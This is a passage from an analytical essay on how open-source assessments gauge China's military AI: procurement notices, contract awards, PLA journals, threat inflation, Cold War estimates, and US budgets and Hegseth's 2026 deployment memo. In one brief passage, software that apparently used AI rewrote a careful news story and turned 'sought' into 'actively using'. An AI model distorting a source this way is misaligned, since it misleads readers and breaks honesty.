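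Some PLA contracts could not lead directly to a fielded system even if the contractors delivered everything they promised. CSET's awards data include a contract with Shanghai Jiao Tong University for research on a control method for neural networks that make decisions, and one with Beijing University of Technology for a "proof-of-concept prototype" of navigation hardware for swarms.

### Who won the contracts

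A contract award is stronger evidence than a request because the buyer has committed to a supplier and usually published a price. But the same awards can support opposite conclusions about who builds China's military AI.

In CSET's data, 1,560 organisations won at least one of the 2,857 contracts. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two. Of these, 243, or 72%, were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership. Yet eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and other military electronics, won the most, with 90. One could fairly conclude from these figures either that private companies make up most of the PLA's regular AI suppliers or that the old defence industry still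 leads.

| Organisations that won at least two contracts | State-owned companies | Nontraditional vendors | Research institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of organisations | 40 | 243 | 55 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 764 | 423 |
| Total of published prices | $242.9 million | $100.8 million | $43.4 million |
| Average published price | $747,340 | $170,048 | $161,438 |

(The 410 is an estimate from the published totals, averages and shares of missing prices.)

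Small private companies rank first by number of suppliers and number of contracts, but state-owned companies win larger contracts and account for about 63% of the total contract value in the table. Contract value is the better guide to where the PLA's most expensive AI projects are, although more than a fifth of the contracts have no published price.

CSET's grouping of companies strengthens both headline findings. Where a subsidiary named its parent organisation, the researchers credited its contracts to the parent, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. This is reasonable, because a large group's contracts would otherwise be split among its subsidiaries. But it moves groups with many subsidiaries up the ranking and counts fewer of those subsidiaries as separate suppliers. China Electronics Technology Group, for example, has hundreds of subsidiaries.

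The 1,222 organisations that won only one contract each together received about 43% of the awards. The researchers did not sort these organisations by type, and neither headline covers them.

The line between state and private companies is also less clear than the table suggests, because CSET relied on companies' own disclosures. The top nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, had 20 contracts. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences, and iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners after the sale. Another nontraditional vendor, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, has a founder who used to help run a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in it.

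CSET counted 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. It reports a 16% increase, but these counts give about 20%. It cannot compare the full years because a batch of notices from early 2023 is missing. CSET concludes that the PLA significantly expanded its AI procurement, which may well be right, but the PLA could also have published a larger share of what it bought.

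### What military journals can prove

Notices show what units want and whom they pay, but usually not how the technology is supposed to work. Military journals help explain this. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals and in news outlets such as *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper. They began with some journals and added others in which PLA-affiliated scientists often published. They used abstracts or summaries when the full article was not available online.

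Most of the research concerned "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Some scientists were working on ways to spot small objects in drone footage or recognise radar jamming. Others were working on keeping a swarm of drones in formation or dividing targets among them. Articles about logistics covered problems such as predicting when aircraft would need fuel and when equipment would fail.

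Papers like these are good evidence of what military scientists are studying and which problems they have not yet solved, since they would not need new methods for solved problems. Wang and colleagues conclude from the number of technical difficulties in the swarm papers that swarming is "an active area of development rather than a mature capability". PLA authors also complain that they lack realistic combat data and that officers do not understand AI well enough. Some worry about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

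Research papers are much weaker evidence than procurement notices of what the PLA has. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using AI to speed up commanders' decisions or make several autonomous systems work together, and no evidence of concrete applications. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200. Testing is a later stage than a paper, but it still comes before delivery.

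Chinese news reports contain detailed stories about AI in logistics, and units of the army, navy and air force all reported using it to manage warehouses. In the journals, by contrast, studies of weapons far outnumber studies of logistics. Relying on only one of these sources could therefore give a misleading picture of the military's priorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise partly because the news media exist to promote the Communist Party's positions and may leave out weaknesses and sensitive subjects.

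Wang and colleagues defend their choice of journals by pointing out that the research in them closely matches the PLA's declared goals. But the match may arise because scientists who want grants and promotion have good reason to write about whatever their leaders have called important, whether or not any unit plans to use the results. The study therefore cannot show whether the papers lead to equipment. Wang and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how often ideas in PLA journals reach deployment.

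Gaps in the journals are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found little about the risk that AI might escalate a conflict, a subject that Western specialists discuss often. They say they cannot tell whether PLA scientists are uninterested in it, write about it only in restricted journals, or regard it as a job for civilian experts.

Papers can settle some questions about how scientists built a system. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train Chinese AI systems for defence. Training one model on another's answers is a common technique and can be much cheaper than preparing training material by hand.

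Researchers know first-hand where their training data came from and normally have to state it in their papers, and a Chinese military scientist has little reason to invent an American source. The papers are strong evidence that some researchers obtained outputs from American models and used them. Estimating how common the practice is would require knowing how many comparable papers do not mention it. A paper or patent also does not show that a model trained this way has left the laboratory, so the "defense systems" that Baptista writes about may be experiments rather than equipment that any unit uses.

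### Following a single system up the ladder

An analyst can sometimes learn more by following one system through different kinds of source. Sichuan Tengden sold its TB-001, a medium-sized armed drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. According to CSET, this was one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete military system. The drone is clearly in service, but the evidence is about the aircraft, not any AI on board.

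Software leaves fewer traces than aircraft, but a few may be among the notices that the researchers set aside. The terms that CSET used to rule out AI include "maintenance", "drone, spare parts" and "drone, battery". Excluding such notices makes sense in a study of AI suppliers. But a unit that orders batteries for a particular drone very probably has the drone, and a unit that pays for another year of software support is probably still using the software. These notices could help an analyst replace the assumed shares of delivered and fielded systems with estimates based on evidence, although they would not show how well the systems work.

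## How open-source assessments overstate or understate a rival

An analyst who treats a request notice as proof that a unit is using AI will probably overstate what the unit can do. An analyst who finds no notice may conclude that the unit has no AI, and will understate what it can do if its soldiers have downloaded a free model.

### Threat inflation and worst-case planning

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. That is the standard because the truth may take decades to come out. An analyst who has seen only a request for DeepSeek but writes that a unit "uses" it has inflated the threat, even if the unit turns out to have been using it. An analyst can also overstate a rival without inflating the threat, if good evidence happened to be misleading. Inflation doesn't require a motive, since a careless translator can cause it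 as easily as a general who wants a larger budget.

Honest worst-case planning can look similar. A planner asks what her government should prepare for, and the answer may be an unlikely event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival will use AI to shut down the national power grid, that the attack would cost $50 billion, and that a $1 billion defence would prevent it. The expected loss without the defence is 0.1 × $50 billion = $5 billion, so the defence is worth buying. The same is true at any probability above 2% ($1 billion ÷ $50 billion).

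The planner inflates the threat only if she overstates the 10% chance. She might tell parliament that the attack is likely, for example, because 10% sounds like a reason to do nothing. The same applies to the PLA's 9,000 requests, which on high assumptions led to 2,700 fielded systems. A cautious planner could reasonably prepare for that many, but an analyst with no evidence for those assumptions could not honestly report 2,700 as her best estimate.

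### Why assessments overstate a rival

Much Chinese writing on military AI describes systems that its authors hope to have. Chinese verbs have no tenses, so a translator often has to judge from context whether an officer means that a system identifies targets or that it will. If the translator wrongly chooses the present tense, the translation describes a hoped-for system as one that already exists.

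Publicity can mislead in the same way. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) draws on PLA media reports about "loyal wingmen", drones that fly beside a piloted jet and support it. The brigade's young pilots were practising in simulators on the ground, though the headline suggests real drones. The wingmen in an earlier exercise described by *PLA Daily* were also computer-generated. The PLA does have real drones of this kind, and an air force promotional video and later television footage showed one, the stealthy GJ-11 combat drone, flying in formation with piloted fighters. But the air force chose what to film, and viewers could not tell how much of the flying the drone's own software did.

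Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Chinese exhibitors want to sell their drones, and American AI developers want to sell to the Pentagon. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers use a "purported" arms race with China to justify faster military adoption of AI and weaker safety standards. They mainly argue that democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable, not the people who build the technology. They don't measure how far companies' claims about China exceed the evidence.

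Commercial interests can also favour a low estimate. As head of Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to China, Jensen Huang said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick counter his claim by citing PLA units that asked for Nvidia chips by name.

Armed forces compete for money, and an alarming rival helps them get it. Researchers who recommend a policy have a similar but weaker incentive to emphasize a threat. McFaul and Bresnick published their article on 20 April 2026, two days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss bills that would tighten restrictions on chips. They declined to comment on particular bills but argued that such restrictions would slow the PLA. An article for that occasion will naturally feature notices about chips and cyber attacks rather than warehouse software. This selection doesn't make any of the examples wrong, but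 a reader could easily mistake them for a typical sample.

Analysts may also assume that a rival thinks as they do, an error called mirror-imaging. An American who reads a Chinese request for an "intelligent" command system may picture something like Maven, because his own forces would build that, even though the buyer wants a searchable archive. Mirror-imaging can also lead to underestimates. An officer who would never field an untested model may wrongly assume that his Chinese counterpart wouldn't either.

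Public debate can exaggerate a threat even when analysts' estimates are right on average. Suppose that the PLA has fielded 100 systems of some kind and that ten analysts independently estimate the number, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 146 and the lowest about 54, each 1.54 standard deviations from the true number. A journalist who wants a striking headline or a politician who wants a larger defence budget will tend to quote the highest, while someone who wants to sell chips to China will prefer the lowest.

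### Why assessments understate a rival

An armed force can keep its most important systems out of public view. Probasco and colleagues found no public notices requesting major weapons, although the PLA plainly buys them, so it must use channels their search did not reach. If it buys its best AI the same way, the public notices will mostly show cheaper, more ordinary projects.

Deception is harder to correct for because it can make a rival look either stronger or weaker than it is. A government that wants to deter an attack may exaggerate its strength, while one planning a surprise may hide it. An analyst who suspects deception therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower her estimate.

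Commercial models make understatement more likely. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical values the models learned in training, so anyone can run them. A unit that downloads one needs no contract for the model and may never publish a notice. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, describes China's open-weight models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight".

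American companies' use of the same models shows how much an outsider can miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Two House committees warned that data of this kind could "drastically understate" real use, because a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records. The committees could ask American executives which models they used, but an analyst studying the PLA has no such option.

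Analysts also find what is easiest to search for. A search for "DeepSeek" finds notices that name DeepSeek, but not a contractor's product that contains the model under another name. It also misses anything a military laboratory built for itself. An analyst may learn a lot about the purchases the PLA advertised and forget that there are others.

### How "asked for" became "uses"

In March 2025 the unit in Anhui issued a notice requesting a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", a cyber range that had to work with DeepSeek and other large models. The notice is some evidence that the unit didn't yet have such a range, or wanted to replace the one it had.

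Thirteen months later, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that the notice showed the PLA "exploring" the use of leading Chinese models in cyber operations, which is about as much as a request can support. But two paragraphs later they wrote, referring to commercial models in general, that their findings "show that the PLA is deploying those models for military use cases". The evidence they had presented still consisted of requests. They expressed caution about comprehensive claims only near the end.

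Their wording on chips changes in a similar way. They write in a heading that the PLA "is acquiring" advanced American chips, but below it they describe requests, such as one from a PLA laboratory in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100s. They also write that their data cannot show on what scale the PLA uses such chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was more careful in its annual report of November 2026. Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026) quotes the commission as writing that China "is seeking" to evade export controls to obtain the most advanced chips.

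In defence of McFaul and Bresnick, they have read thousands of notices and had further research on the way. An armed force that publishes hundreds of requests for AI hardware has probably received some of it, and at least one PLA unit is very likely using a commercial model. But a reader can't establish either point from the requests McFaul and Bresnick quote.

The two House committees published their report on 20 November 2026. They investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to the press release announcing the report (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The PLA's purchasing records were supporting evidence, and included a notice for a military cyber range with DeepSeek that called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same two functions as in the Anhui notice.

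IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency story about the report, dates this notice to 10 July, so it is apparently different from the Anhui notice, which dates from March 2025. The story gives no year for the July notice but does give one for a 2024 notice, so the July notice is probably from 2026. The story does not name the unit.

The wording may match because the Anhui unit advertised its project again after the first attempt failed, in which case the July notice suggests that it still had no range sixteen months later. Another unit may also have copied the specification, which would mean the PLA wanted two ranges. An analyst who assumes there are two units may therefore count a failed purchase as a sign of growth.

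IANS describes other records that also fall short of proof of use. In October 2024 the military asked for models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to run on an office network. In May it requested comments, an even earlier step than requesting bids, on a project to run four families of Chinese models on a network without internet access. The military would use them to write software and build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A notice of 2 July called for DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to help write medical records.

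The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu had some kind of link to the unit, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The House Homeland Security Committee lists a classified annex in the report's contents, so the committees may know more than they published.

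The committees have stronger evidence about the models themselves. They cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which identified a Zhipu model as the most capable for cyber operations of any open-weight model yet released. Others can download the model and repeat the tests. The committees are vaguer about the danger to companies that use Chinese models. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" because they warn of growing risks that ordinary security checks might not detect. A company can hardly disprove a danger of that kind, and Uren points out that much the same could be true of any AI system.

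IANS carefully reported that the military "sought" DeepSeek. It explained that the notice described what the military wanted to buy, and added that the committees had not identified a live operation in which the military had used the model. Within minutes, the website ChinaTechNews.com published *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), which covers almost the same points as the IANS story. But its opening sentence describes China's military as "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training, while its second sentence still describes the military as only seeking servers. According to a note at the end, the text came from a news agency, AI had "refined" it for readability, and no human editor had reviewed it.

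"Asked for" became "uses" twice. McFaul and Bresnick made the change when they generalized from one notice, although they later qualified the claim. In November, someone, probably using AI software, made the same change when rewriting a careful news story.

Earlier, in July, the same website had changed the subject rather than the verb when it retold the Reuters story about Chinese military researchers who had used American models. Its headline, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), drops the word "researchers", though the article's first sentence keeps it. Many of those researchers work for the armed forces, so the headline isn't exactly false, but a reader will probably imagine combat units rather than laboratories.

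### The missile gap and the first Soviet bomb

Nobody can yet compare estimates of China's military AI with the true figures. Declassified Cold War records make that comparison possible for other weapons, and American agencies made both serious overestimates and serious underestimates.

In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to deploy 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviets had recently tested such a missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

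| Date and source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958, joint estimate | capacity for 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 launchers |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | about 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
| Later count for 1961 | 4 operational launchers, plus a few test pads |

The estimate fell in large part because American satellites had begun to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960. The Soviet Union had chosen to deploy very few of its first missiles, which were bulky and slow to prepare, and to wait for a better design. The 1958 figures were estimates of what the Soviet Union *could* build. The agencies also assumed that Moscow wanted a sizeable force as soon as practicable, and politicians treated that possible force as the expected one.

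The Air Force dissent suggests that budget interests also mattered. The Air Force wanted more missiles and gave the highest figure, while the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, tended to give lower ones. But honest differences in method could have produced the same pattern.

In 1949 the CIA erred in the other direction, underestimating the Soviet Union. On 20 September it estimated that the Soviets could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. They had already tested their first bomb on 29 August. An American aircraft had collected radioactive particles from the explosion on 3 September, but specialists were still analysing them when the CIA issued its estimate.

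Soviet secrecy had left the agency's analysts with little direct evidence. They also didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project, so they overestimated how long the Soviets would need. Military AI offers a similar shortcut. The Chinese researchers whom Baptista describes could learn from American models without repeating all the work that had gone into them. An analyst who considers only China's own chips and engineers could therefore underestimate how fast it is progressing.

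These cases can't show which kind of error is more common, because historians remember them for how wrong the estimates were. The agencies also relied heavily on secret sources, so neither case is a pure test of open-source work. Both corrections depended on physical evidence, launch sites in one case and radioactive dust in the other, and a language model on a military network leaves nothing comparable for an aircraft or a satellite to find.

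### Chinese doubts about the PLA

Some of the strongest evidence against alarming assessments comes from China. In a 2024 study, CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. China's leaders expected AI to be central to future wars, but many of the officers and scholars who wrote the articles doubted that the PLA was ready. They pointed to shortages of usable military data, weaknesses in sensors and communication networks, and inadequate testing. More recently, Wang and colleagues found some of the same complaints in PLA writings.

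There are good reasons to take such complaints seriously. Chinese censors have little to gain from letting an officer invent a weakness in a military journal. The complaints are often specific, and some match what the PLA tries to buy. If authors write that the PLA lacks labelled data and units then ask for help labelling data, the two sources support each other. A unit that asks for help is also admitting a need, so readers of the Anhui notice can be alarmed by what the unit wanted or reassured by what it apparently lacked.

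But self-criticism has its own biases. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has complained about the PLA's readiness, and military newspapers repeat approved phrases such as the "five incapables", a list of things that some commanders cannot do, including judging a situation and making decisions. An officer who repeats such a phrase may be showing loyalty, so fifty articles that contain it aren't fifty independent observations. A scientist who wants a grant also has reason to begin by describing a serious problem that his method would solve.

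Chinese authors often compare the PLA with American forces, and much of what they know about those forces comes from American publications. If those publications exaggerate what American AI can do, Chinese authors will exaggerate how far behind the PLA is. University scholars may also know nothing about the most secret projects, and the people who run those projects can't write about them.

Feigned weakness seems unlikely as a general explanation for the problems these articles describe, though some authors might be trying to mislead foreigners. Many writers would have to fill technical journals with false problems that their own colleagues might then try to solve. A more ordinary difficulty is that the articles in CSET's review appeared before DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. Capable open-weight models may since have solved some of the problems described, but those models would not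 have given the PLA better sensors or realistic combat data.

Chinese self-criticism is fairly reliable evidence that a particular shortage existed when the author wrote. It is much weaker evidence about how the PLA compares with American forces, or about what its most secret units have.

### When the original documents disappear

Outsiders could settle some of these questions by reading the original requests that CSET collected, but those are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues also do not cite them individually, so a reader who doubts an example has no title or reference number to search for in an archive.

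The name of the system in the Anhui notice suggests training, but "intelligent attack" in a training range could mean software that helps soldiers break into networks or an automated opponent for soldiers learning to defend them. The full Chinese text might show which. It might also give a budget and a deadline, which would help distinguish a large project from a small trial. If the unit's name were known, an analyst could compare the request with the one from July.

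CSET may have good reason to withhold references, since links could show the PLA which documents foreigners had found and encourage it to remove similar ones. But without references, outsiders have to trust the centre's translations, sorting and choice of examples. Other researchers can apply the same method to new notices, which would test the method but could not reveal a mistranslation in the old ones.

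Without the documents, readers also can't easily tell how many independent sources support a claim. The cyber range appears in McFaul and Bresnick's article, the committees' report, the IANS story and on ChinaTechNews.com, but all four are based on at most two notices, perhaps for a single project.

### Whether assessments lean upwards

Researchers could test for a general upward bias with only ten past estimates, if they chose them without regard to how they turned out and had a reliable later count for each. If estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least nine of the ten would be too high is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, so that result would be strong evidence of bias. Nobody has published such a set for military AI, because hardly any of the later counts exist.

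The retellings above described a request as use, or researchers as the military, and each change made the PLA sound more advanced. This is evidence of threat inflation in a handful of texts, one of which AI software had probably rewritten, but it doesn't show that the usual assessment is too high. If anything, some official judgements lean towards caution about what China has achieved. The Pentagon dismissed much of the AI on show at Zhuhai as aspirational or modest, and the U.S. Intelligence Community named no Chinese military AI system in service.

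Overstatement is also easier to catch than understatement. When a report says the PLA "uses" a system, anyone can check the procurement notice and see that the PLA was only asking for one. But nobody outside the PLA can cite an unpublished notice to show that a report missed a system. A collection of known errors would therefore contain too many overestimates even if analysts understated the PLA just as often.

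Open-source assessments may generally overstate rivals' military AI, but this has not been shown. The argument about accidents requires only the weaker claim in its second premise, that such assessments *can* overstate a rival, and the wording of the DeepSeek claims is enough to support that.

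## Whether competition makes governments deploy military AI sooner

An overstated assessment can lead to an accident only if someone believes it and hurries a system into service as a result. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and told his staff that "speed wins". The third premise of the argument about accidents is that a perceived rival advance makes a government speed up like this, and the fourth is that speeding up reduces testing. American documents are the best evidence on both premises, because the United States publishes its military budgets and some of its orders in detail.

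### Arms race or security dilemma

Officials often call competition in military AI an arms race, but political scientists use the term more narrowly. A test Michael D. Wallace proposed in 1979 requires the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of rivalry, not domestic politics. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength and must design their defence policies largely around each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%.

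A security dilemma, as Robert Jervis described it in 1978, is a more general situation in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. It can arise even if neither state wants a war or spends unusual sums. Suppose one country automates its air defences so that they fire within two seconds. It may only want to protect its cities, but its neighbour's pilots are now in more danger, so the neighbour automates its own forces to keep up. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised this worry in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors let machines make decisions and the machines were faster, "even if they're bad".

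Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, because it may deter an attack, and that arming can be rational even if the rival will arm in response. Arming does harm when that response leaves both sides worse off. Germany, for example, developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and neither army gained much.

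In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI was a security dilemma rather than an arms race. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions on strength and rivalry, but thought they did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon would spend $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.

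The 0.7% is AI's share of the Pentagon's budget, but Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can grow very fast. The share still matters because Wallace measured total military spending. Doubling AI spending would have raised the Pentagon's total by only 0.7%, so AI could not have raised the whole budget by more than 10%.

### The American budget for 2027

Scharre's figure is badly out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) gives the increase as about 42%.

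Congress is unlikely to approve all of it. The request includes $350 billion that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). In the previous year's budget cycle, Congress approved about $150 billion for defence through reconciliation, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The growth rate therefore depends on whether one counts reconciliation money.

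| What the comparison includes | 2026 | 2027 | Rise | Rise after 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full request | $1,021bn | $1,450bn | 42% | 38% |
| No reconciliation money in 2027 | $1,021bn | $1,100bn | 8% | 5% |
| No reconciliation money in either year | $871bn | $1,100bn | 26% | 23% |

(The 2026 total follows from the officials' 42%. The last row assumes that this total included all $150 billion, and the 3% is an assumed rate of inflation.)

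The middle row better shows how much more money the armed forces would have, and the last row better shows how fast their regular budget would grow. The United States could be either spending normally or racing by Wallace's thresholds.

The rest of his test is harder to meet. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is faster than normal but below 10%. Outsiders think this budget omits some military spending, but that doesn't show that the omitted part is growing faster. The American increase also has causes other than rivalry with China. The request includes $36 billion under the heading "Warrior Ethos", mostly for housing and other facilities on bases. Rogers said any smaller bill would have to fill the hole in the budget "that Venezuela and Iran have created". Meink, Wilsbach and Saltzman (2026), who lead the Air Force and Space Force, told a House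 subcommittee that they did not have "the luxury of focusing on a single adversary".

AI's share of the request is much larger than 0.7%. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for government-owned AI computing, $2.4 billion for secret "AI-enabled deterrence" and $0.5 billion for the projects Hegseth launched in January, which together are 3.4% of the request. Adding drones, counter-drone defences and other autonomous systems brings the total to about $123 billion, or 8.5%, although much of that pays for airframes, depots and interceptors rather than AI. The year before, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, about 1.3% of its request, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The categories don't match exactly, but no plausible adjustment would eliminate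 the increase.

Even so, AI and autonomy would account for only about a quarter of the total increase. If both years' figures excluded them, the request would still rise by roughly 32%. The $46 billion for computing is slightly less than the $48.7 billion for critical minerals. Congress may refuse most of the money for AI and autonomy. The Senate's bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, less than an eighth of the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon wanted for its main drone programme. But ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the Pentagon may give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones if Congress doesn't approve the reconciliation money.

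Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds, even though his figure does not. The United States may be starting a general military build-up on the scale of an arms race, but AI is only one part of it, and China's published spending has not grown as fast.

Spending is also a poor measure of how quickly a government is trying to deploy military AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four companies contracts worth up to $800 million to develop military uses of their AI models, less than 0.1% of that year's budget request. An armed force can give millions of people access to a commercial model without visibly changing its total spending. The orders it gives are better evidence than its budget of how quickly it intends to deploy the model.

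### The American strategy of January 2026

Hegseth set out those orders in a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He uses the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had advised officials to avoid. He tells commanders to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

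Hegseth doesn't define "alignment," and the sentences around it concern how quickly the Pentagon learns and adopts technology. In AI research the word usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers intended, so he may have been telling officials to accept systems that don't behave quite as intended. But it can also mean that departments agree on a plan, so he may only have been telling officials to stop waiting for everyone to agree. Both readings put speed first, but only the first concerns the safety of the system itself.

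The deadlines are clearer.

| Time allowed | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 7 days | An office that refuses data to the Pentagon's AI office justifies the refusal |
| 30 days | Each service and command picks at least three projects to speed up |
| 30 days from public release | The latest commercial models go into service |
| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
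| 180 days | AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| Six months | Users demonstrate the seven "pace-setting projects" |

The 30-day rule for models will probably affect testing most, because it applies again each time a company releases a new model. A supplier with four releases a year would give testers four deadlines a year. Meeting those deadlines is a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wants longer trials may lose the contract. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. One of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, gives chatbots to about three million staff, many of whom will use them for office work. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", where a mistake could kill someone.

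Hegseth's memo also requires the Pentagon's AI office to report "deployment velocity" and cycle times every month for the seven projects, and to rank other projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. A system that fails often might score badly for effect, but the memo's public pages contain no separate measure of errors, accidents or completed tests. A slow, careful programme could therefore lose funding to a fast one before anybody knew which system was safer. A secret annex may contain other measures.

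One sentence in the memo appears to treat testing as an obstacle, although its grammar is muddled. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read strictly, "blockers to" testing are things that slow tests down, so removing them could mean more testing. But "and other policies that inhibit" implies that testing is itself one of the policies that slow fielding. The second reading fits the rest of the passage better, since Hegseth goes on to say that officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

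Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board can therefore waive many of the Pentagon's own rules, though not Congress's testing rules. For example, Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, is department policy, and Hegseth makes no exception for it in the memo.

The definition of rushed deployment depends on the testing that a programme or its rules required, so waivers complicate it. If a board waives a required six-month trial, a unit that then receives the system has broken no rule. To find out whether haste reduced testing, an analyst has to compare the system's testing with the requirements that applied before the waiver. Otherwise, a government that abolished its tests would appear to have no rushed deployments.

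Hegseth still wants systems tested, but his plans move some testing from before deployment to after it. He proposes "continuous field experimentation", in which soldiers try systems, report problems within days and receive updates quickly. One of the seven projects would improve simulations, and another would pair elite units with technology companies to try out swarms.

### What has happened to testing

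The Pentagon's testing of AI was weak before the latest push. A RAND assessment that Congress ordered in 2019 found it "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", as quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, ordered a new framework for testing and monitoring AI.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from about 94 government staff to 46 and, at least temporarily, ended its contractor support. He said some of the office's work duplicated others' work and slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

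Congress created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services still run most of the trials, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the trials were adequate and the weapon worked. A smaller office leaves fewer people outside the services to notice if they cancel tests, though it doesn't mean that they have cancelled any. The effect on AI is harder to judge, because the office concentrates on large programmes and the Pentagon buys much of its AI as software or through small contracts.

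Later that year Congress considered loosening the legal requirements as well. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) reports that the annual defence policy bill, as it stood in October 2025, would have rolled back some of the tests of whether a contractor's promises are technically feasible and meet the armed forces' needs. The bill would also have required contractors to provide less information on costs.

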